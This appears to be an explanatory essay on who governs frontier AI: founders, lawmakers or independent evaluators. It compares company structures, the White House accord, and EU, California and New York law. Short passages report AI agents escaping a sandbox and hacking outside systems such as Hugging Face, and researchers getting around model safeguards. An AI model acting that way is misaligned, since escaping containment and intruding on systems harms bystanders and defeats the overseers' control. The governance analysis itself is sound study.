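# Who should govern AI: founders, lawmakers or independent evaluators

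## The decisions that steer AI and the three groups that claim them

AI governance is the laws, institutions and company decisions that determine who may build artificial intelligence, how, and for what use. Most of the current dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three groups claim a say in what those companies do next. Founders and executives run the companies, lawmakers can bind them by law, and a looser group of evaluators and officials wants to see evidence before anyone gives the companies permission to proceed.

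The term has no fixed boundary because the most advanced models keep changing, so governments write their own definitions. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies the term "covered frontier model" only to models that pass a threshold of skill in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency sets that threshold, using a classified test. The definition would exclude a model that had alarming abilities in biology but was mediocre at hacking.

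### Five decisions and who takes them

"Governing the trajectory of AI" is a grand phrase for five fairly concrete kinds of decision.

- Training. A company starts a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and chooses its size and what goes into it.
- Internal use. Staff can put a finished or half-finished model to work inside the company before any customer sees it, including on the job of building its successor.
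- Release. The company offers the model to customers from its own servers, or it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to copy.
- Pace. This is how soon the next generation follows and how much checking happens in between. Nobody settles it in one meeting. It falls out of many choices about spending, staffing and deadlines.
- Halting or withdrawing. Someone stops a run, switches off a model or takes it off the market. With published weights this option mostly disappears, because the copies stay where they are.

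Earlier decisions about AI can limit later ones. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on institutional control of frontier AI, that a release may come after hundreds of earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Much may already be decided by the time a release reaches the board.

Holders of each decision, December 2026:

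| Decision | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Company | Company | Company |
| Internal use | Company | Company | Company |
| Release | Company, with voluntary government testing and some federal pressure | Company; the European Commission can evaluate the model and restrict access | Company, with voluntary government testing |
| Pace | Each company for itself | Each company for itself | Each company for itself |
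| Halting or withdrawing | Company; the Commerce Department forced one shutdown, on disputed authority | Company; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Company; no government power to halt |

A company needs no government's permission to train an AI model or use it internally in any of the three jurisdictions. The American order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but these deal with transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer promises that, if tests show a model can do a certain harmful thing, it will put certain protections in place before going further. How much these laws achieve depends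 on how states carry them out, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to matter well outside the state.

Europe has gone further. Providers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks that include loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. This duty affects how a company proceeds, but the company does not need permission to proceed. Britain has no frontier AI statute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including weak controls on training, containment and internal use.

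Who controls release is less clear, at least in the United States. On paper, a developer may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that such a scheme leaves gaps if major developers don't take part. In practice, however, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The think tank commentary in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took this as proof that the voluntary order was an involuntary system of preapproval, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also writes of "de facto" licensing. This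 is hard for outsiders to judge because the White House finalized its testing framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. A writer for Just Security argued that, to impose a binding licence, the president would have to point to an existing statute or get a new one from Congress.

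The Commission has the widest formal powers to halt AI, and it has held them only since August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article of the EU's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a Commission spokesman told reporters on September 11 (quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen, 2026). These three measures affect a model's presence on the European market and would not stop a training run in California. The AI Office began with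 a much milder step, sending model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

The United States has no such list of powers, but its government caused a worldwide shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls the legal basis shaky. The department relied on export control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American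 server. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that Commerce could hardly have used its list of controlled items instead, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to that list. An Anthropic customer has sued.

No single group controls the pace of AI development. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow itself but not the others, and they see the same problem among countries. Governments can put outside pressure on companies' pace, but they do not always push for caution. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, recounts that President Trump threatened the frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development, some weeks before their leaders signed a voluntary White House accord on self-regulation.

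### Founders, lawmakers and evidence-demanding leaders

Founder control means that a company's founders, executives and board make the decisions on training and release. Some of these people founded nothing, but the best known did: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. Their claim rests first on the fact that they already make most of the decisions in the table. They also employ the people who know the models best.

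Lawmakers are elected legislatures and the agencies that act on powers those legislatures grant. They include Congress, the state legislatures, the European Parliament, the British Parliament, and the AI Office when it enforces the AI Act. Their claim to govern AI rests on election. The Commons committee argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It is sometimes unclear whether an agency is acting for lawmakers. When the Commerce Department acted in June, it invoked a statute that Congress passed in 2018, but unless that statute covers hosted AI models, the department was acting on its own.

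An evidence-demanding leader is anyone with a say over AI who makes permission depend on evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this position when it objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". But the label describes a rule for deciding as much as a group of people. A founder can follow the rule, as Amodei did in committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. A safety framework, if the company keeps to it, is the same rule in written form. A legislature can follow it too, and the Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. Officials can also act without following it. By Anthropic's account, the June letter gave no specifics of the government's security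 concern.

The rule is usually put into practice by an independent evaluator, a public or private body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a prominent public example. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) says AISI has more than 100 technical specialists because the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products. AISI is part of the government but still counts as an independent evaluator because the criterion is independence from the developer.

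### Building, checking and stopping

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating oversight as one thing. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They observe that different parties hold these powers and that no structure connects them.

Checks on AI take two forms, evaluations and audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network. An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices, using information the public cannot see. It might check whether the company ran the tests its safety framework promised. A company may pass an audit because it followed all its procedures and still have a dangerous model.

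Stop authority is the power to prevent, suspend or reverse a training run, a release or a use. Advice does not count, however expert or public. Rosenbacke and colleagues include this power in their definition of control, which requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while intervention can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for it if they fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can halt the system, from institutional control, which is whether someone has the information, independence and time to decide to halt it. The technical ability to halt a system is of little use if no one is authorized to use it.

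In their summary, companies build and decide, evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate inside their own borders. Britain fits this description well, since AISI tests models that companies choose to show it, and the Commons committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats. A month later, the committee still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among the ten gaps it identified.

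The summary fits the other two jurisdictions less well. In the American case of June, the stop came first, and evidence of checking is hard to find. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but Rasser could not establish whether any third party had validated the finding. The EU's AI Office has the power both to check and to stop models, but it may lack staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

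A stop also needs defined triggers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, or sealed environment. Agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox in July 2026. Most existing government powers apply at release or afterward, which is late if the danger arises during training or internal use.

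### Criteria for comparing the claims

Six questions can go to a founder, a legislature and an evaluator in the same words.

- Knowledge: what can they see of the model and the company, and can they understand it?
- Incentives: what do they gain or lose by saying yes, and by saying no?
- Consent of the governed: did the people who bear the risk have any part in choosing them or their rules?
- Accountability: must they explain their decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences?
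- Speed: can they decide in time for the decision to matter?
- Power to stop: can they halt something, or only object?

Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar list from theories of regulation and organizations: authority, information, independence, accountability and time. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses political theory to list legitimacy, accountability, the capacity to correct or shut down a system, freedom from arbitrary power, decision at the lowest workable level, and resilience under stress. Neither list is enough on its own, because Rosenbacke's has no real counterpart to consent and Rost's has none to speed. Rost's criteria of resilience and the right level of government matter more for designing a whole system than for choosing among claimants.

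Knowledge belongs first on the list. Rost argues that oversight assumes an overseer who can independently evaluate what they oversee, and that this assumption weakens for everyone, presumably including company staff, as models outgrow their overseers. Consent is the hardest of the six to measure. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans would support independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll shows support for outside rules, but not whether Congress, an evaluator or an industry body should write them.

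## Control by founders and company boards

Founders and executives already make most decisions about frontier AI, so the case for founder control is largely a case for leaving things as they are. Supporters argue that developers know their systems better than anyone else does, can act within hours, and have a strong motive to prevent a disaster because one would ruin them. They also argue that the leading companies have legal structures that bind the people in charge to a mission beyond profit.

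### Knowing best and being in charge

After meeting AI executives at the White House on September 29, 2026, President Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He has a point, because outsiders have to ask for the training data, unreleased versions of a model and internal test results that a developer's staff already have.

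But "the company knows" can mean that an engineer knows and the chief executive does not, or prefers not to know. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that, on the day of that meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Defenders of founder control can answer that outsiders would have done no better, because they would never have seen the warnings. That is true only while outsiders lack access, and the employee-level access that Anthropic has promised evaluators would weaken the argument considerably.

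Even if developers do know best, that may not entitle them to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without consent. Estlund also argues that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, even if they all accept that some people know more than others. He thinks power over others needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and an expert's confidence in his own judgment does not provide one.

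Companies can reasonably reply that they don't rule anyone. They sell a product that customers may decline, and no firm needs a mandate to launch one. This reply works for customers and investors, but not for bystanders such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had agreed to nothing before OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Estlund's objection is strongest where a company imposes risks on people outside its contracts. It would apply equally to an independent evaluator who claimed the right to decide because of superior knowledge, but it leaves experts free to advise whoever holds the authority.

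### Speed and the fear of ruin

Congress provides some of the best evidence that legislation can lag behind AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly because the technology had moved on. A company can restrict a model without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cybersecurity, only through a limited access program, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report.

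But executives can use the same speed to release a model sooner. At OpenAI the warnings reportedly came months ahead, so lack of time does not explain the failure to act. This premise also conflicts somewhat with the one about mission, because a company that gives a trust or a foundation a say in its decisions has to wait for an answer. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, says such arrangements can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business (Gioino, 2026, in *Harvard Law*, a Fortune article on a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter). A company slowed by its own trustees would probably still act faster than Congress.

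Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it might face large and unpredictable legal claims. Companies have a real motive to avoid disaster, but it is limited because a company can lose no more than it is worth, and its shareholders no more than they invested. The worst accidents could do far more damage than that. A founder who weighs a small chance of such an accident against a lead over rivals would count all of the gain but only part of the loss.

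Smaller accidents may do a company surprisingly little financial damage. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue, and it survived. However, Basu also reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Safety concerns did affect a large decision at OpenAI, though it was about selling shares rather than releasing a model.

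### Founder shares, foundations and trusts

The fourth premise depends on company law. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. A founder who sells most of the company's shares therefore risks losing control of it. Frontier developers have changed this arrangement in three main ways, each of which alters either who elects the board or what its directors must consider.

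Some founders keep control through shares that carry many more votes than their share of the profits would suggest. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Technology companies that listed this way since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. That is evidence about returns to investors, and nobody has shown that it carries over to safety. Founder shares protect a founder's decision to turn down profitable but dangerous business or to take it. Mark Zuckerberg has such shares at Meta, and the listing of SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk. By contrast, Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, and his employer can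 replace him.

A second device is the public benefit corporation, a form of company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance a stated public purpose with the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors' duty is weakened by limits on who can enforce it. Delaware allows only stockholders with a minimum holding to sue over the balance, so other people cannot, even though the company's stated purpose is to benefit them.

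The third device is a guardian, a body without a financial stake that chooses directors to protect the company's mission. OpenAI's guardian is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which the company grew. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has been able to appoint every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust has five seats, and in October 2026 four were filled, by a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

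Who can choose and dismiss whom, late 2026:

| Position | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board | The board |
| Directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects and removes four; the founders' special share decides the vote on three |
| Guardians | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | Trustees choose trustees, for renewable one-year terms |

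The table includes nobody from outside the companies. The guardians choose one another, and neither the public nor its elected representatives vote at any level. Fried also questions how separate OpenAI's guardian is from the company. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried says Altman chose that board himself.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has significant formal power, but it does not publish its decisions. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board makes this complaint in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, noting that OpenAI added mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution from former employees and others. The committee may have examined the features and approved them for good reasons, but outsiders have no way to tell.

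### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors, including Microsoft, could not remove the directors. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

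OpenAI's board could lawfully dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out. The nonprofit's bylaws gave the board its authority, but the company's value depended on employees who could quit. Those employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed the mission they were trying to protect. "He's still there," Fried says of Altman, while prominent safety researchers and the directors who cared about safety have left.

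He and Reiter compare the episode with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. Both cases suggest that directors who are meant to protect a company's mission may lose their power when they use it. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI's directors weakened their own position by giving the staff and the public almost no explanation. They might have held out if they had documented their case and had a successor ready.

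It is also uncertain how much the dispute concerned safety. Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted partly on safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. In a lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI and lost in May 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

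The Foundation has one advantage over the 2023 board. State attorneys general made its duty to focus on safety and security a term of the 2025 restructuring, so an elected official could object if it neglected that duty. Fried thinks that if the terms hindered a stock market listing, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen them.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic designed its trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as the company's lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required supermajority was to grow over time. Fried calls this provision a kill switch and thinks it makes the structure workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not go too far. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's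 Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same provision as the main defect. If stockholders can overrule the trust, it can protect the mission only when they do not strongly object.

Both judgments predate Anthropic's public listing in November 2026, which shifted a good deal of power to the founders. Anthropic issued a single "Class F" share to a limited liability company whose members are the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no right to profits, while all the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%. Anthropic told investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

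The founders vote their special share by majority. If they cannot reach one, its votes split the way the ordinary shares' votes do. A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, by selling too many shares or for "cause", and the special share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The founders' power stops short of a board majority because the general vote fills only three seats (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), two of which Dario and Daniela Amodei hold.

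On paper the trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three and dismiss Dario Amodei. In practice several things make this less likely.

- The founders may be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting them do so if the employees, who have their own class of voting stock for certain matters, join them. On that reading, the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to resign could defeat Anthropic's trust by voting. The emergency exit that Fried valued as a check by investors would have become largely a tool of the founders.
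- An empty seat can matter. In early October one of the trust's four board seats had no occupant, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties, unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.
- Trustees are close to the company they oversee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but trustees who might later work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with it.
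- Some of the rules were secret until at least shortly before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

The trust's job is also narrower than its name suggests. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the filing that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice. The company must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust's directors a chance to object. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. If he is right, it probably would not halt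 a training run, even though its directors might have the votes to do so.

Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, mostly without votes, and public shareholders cannot win a general vote against united founders. This supports the claim that the company's structure protects its mission from Wall Street. The structure offers less protection from financial pressure. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and roughly $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The founders therefore need to keep revenue coming in, which gives them a reason to keep releasing models.

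### The record of voluntary promises

If governance structures bind companies to a mission, the companies should keep their promises even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

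These scores measure disclosure. A company may guard its weights well but not say so, for fear of helping thieves, so some of the zeros may not reflect neglect. A good disclosure record is also weak evidence of how a company will act when a safety warning threatens a launch. OpenAI had the best score, but its executives reportedly ignored safety warnings the following year.

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, is broader. The institute is an advocacy group that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is not neutral, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including Meta and xAI, got some form of D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that exceeds human ability. The ranking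 gives some support to the idea that mission structures help, since the two companies with guardians scored highest. But they scored only slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which has none, and eight companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from that of founders who already cared about safety.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was for some years the leading example of a promise that could put a company at a real disadvantage. In the versions from 2023 to 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. It largely dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

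The reasoning is worth considering. If one careful company stops and its rivals do not, the rivals take the lead and the careful company loses much of its influence over how the technology develops, without obviously making anyone safer. But this competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment that lapses when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection in the situations it was meant for. Anthropic made the change with both its public benefit charter and its trust in place. The trustees either agreed with the change or could not prevent it, and outsiders can't tell which because the trust has no duty to publish its deliberations.

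Anthropic has since applied the same logic to calls to slow frontier development. Mowshowitz infers from the filing that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Kaplan's argument supports rules that bind every developer, and no founder can impose such rules.

The companies have also shown restraint. Besides limiting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it chose not to build image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, to save computing power for research and safety. Founders with secure control can make such choices without asking shareholders. These are real examples, but they come from the company's own prospectus, and they were smaller sacrifices than stopping work on its main product would be. Giving up video generation did not put Anthropic behind in the race that Kaplan was worried about.

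### The White House accord

The largest experiment in founder control is now a joint one. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Under this one-page document the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing":

- technical controls on what models can do, including measures to keep them from hacking into systems;
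- an internal team with the power to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend;
- an external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews reports on how the company is complying.

The accord has no enforcer, and Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive consumers about their own practices. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised cooperating with AI companies rather than regulating them. The signatories were more cautious. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. The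 text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out stricter rules.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning has some weight because the government had already forced Anthropic to shut down two models in June, but the task force did not specify what action it would take, so companies can't know the penalty in advance.

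On December 3 the task force and the six companies added deadlines, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

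The dates make the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023, because by February anyone should be able to ask whether a company has an auditor and whether its committee has met. But they do not make it much stronger. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they have a conflict of interest because the companies will choose and pay them. A company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous.

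Board reviews depend on how each company is structured. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so both companies may need to change little to comply. At Meta, Zuckerberg has most of the votes to elect the nominally independent directors who will review compliance.

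## Control by lawmakers

A legislature can force an unwilling company to comply, which neither a founder nor the White House accord can do. Supporters add that elected representatives have the public's consent, and that voters and courts can undo their mistakes. They also argue that weighing AI's dangers against its benefits is a choice about values, which technical skill cannot settle. Critics answer that legislators know little about AI, defer too much to the industry, seldom agree, and have limited power beyond their borders.

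### Consent and the level of risk

California's frontier AI law addresses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A draft bill in the House of Representatives uses the same figures, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). No experiment could show that 50 is a better threshold than 40, so somebody has to choose, and legislators have to defend their choice to people who could be harmed. They can also answer the question Estlund puts to experts, "what makes you boss?", because they claim authority from an election rather than from superior knowledge.

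This argument gives lawmakers a good claim to set the level of acceptable risk, but a weaker one to judge whether a given model exceeds it. Whether a particular model would help an amateur make a pathogen, for example, is a question of fact, and a vote is a poor way to answer it.

AI laws also affect people who have little or no say over who makes or enforces them. A California statute affects models that people use in Ohio and India, and those people cannot vote for California's legislators. Voters in the EU have only indirect control over the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, because national governments nominate its members.

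Polls suggest that most Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so effectively. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. But the Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A similar share, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Both surveys predate the agent incidents of summer 2026, which may have shifted opinion.

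### What enacted law requires

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain most of the binding duties on frontier developers. All three cover models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
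| Threshold for the heaviest duties | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
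| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two tiers of European rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. As a rough guide, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore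 poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed that threshold or will cross it. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training.

*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls such thresholds arbitrary because they measure computing power rather than risk. The criticism is fair, but the European threshold is only a presumption and is less rigid than the American ones. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than its size suggests, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that worries it.

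A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe but only $1 million per violation in California. A Californian fine would therefore matter to it mainly because of the publicity.

### Disclosure and permission

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model, but no official has to read or approve the report first. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives California some information about internal use, which most government powers don't cover, but no power to stop it.

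SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so breaking a promise in the framework can violate state law. The weakness is that the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law appears to allow a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company largely dropped its promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards.

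A company that drafts its own framework can also word it in a way that leaves room to dispute what it requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy.

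California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, that kept the transparency requirements but dropped the prohibition.

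Illinois has since gone further by requiring developers to undergo annual third-party audits, the first such mandate according to Beier and MacCarthy. The state still does not require developers to obtain a license.

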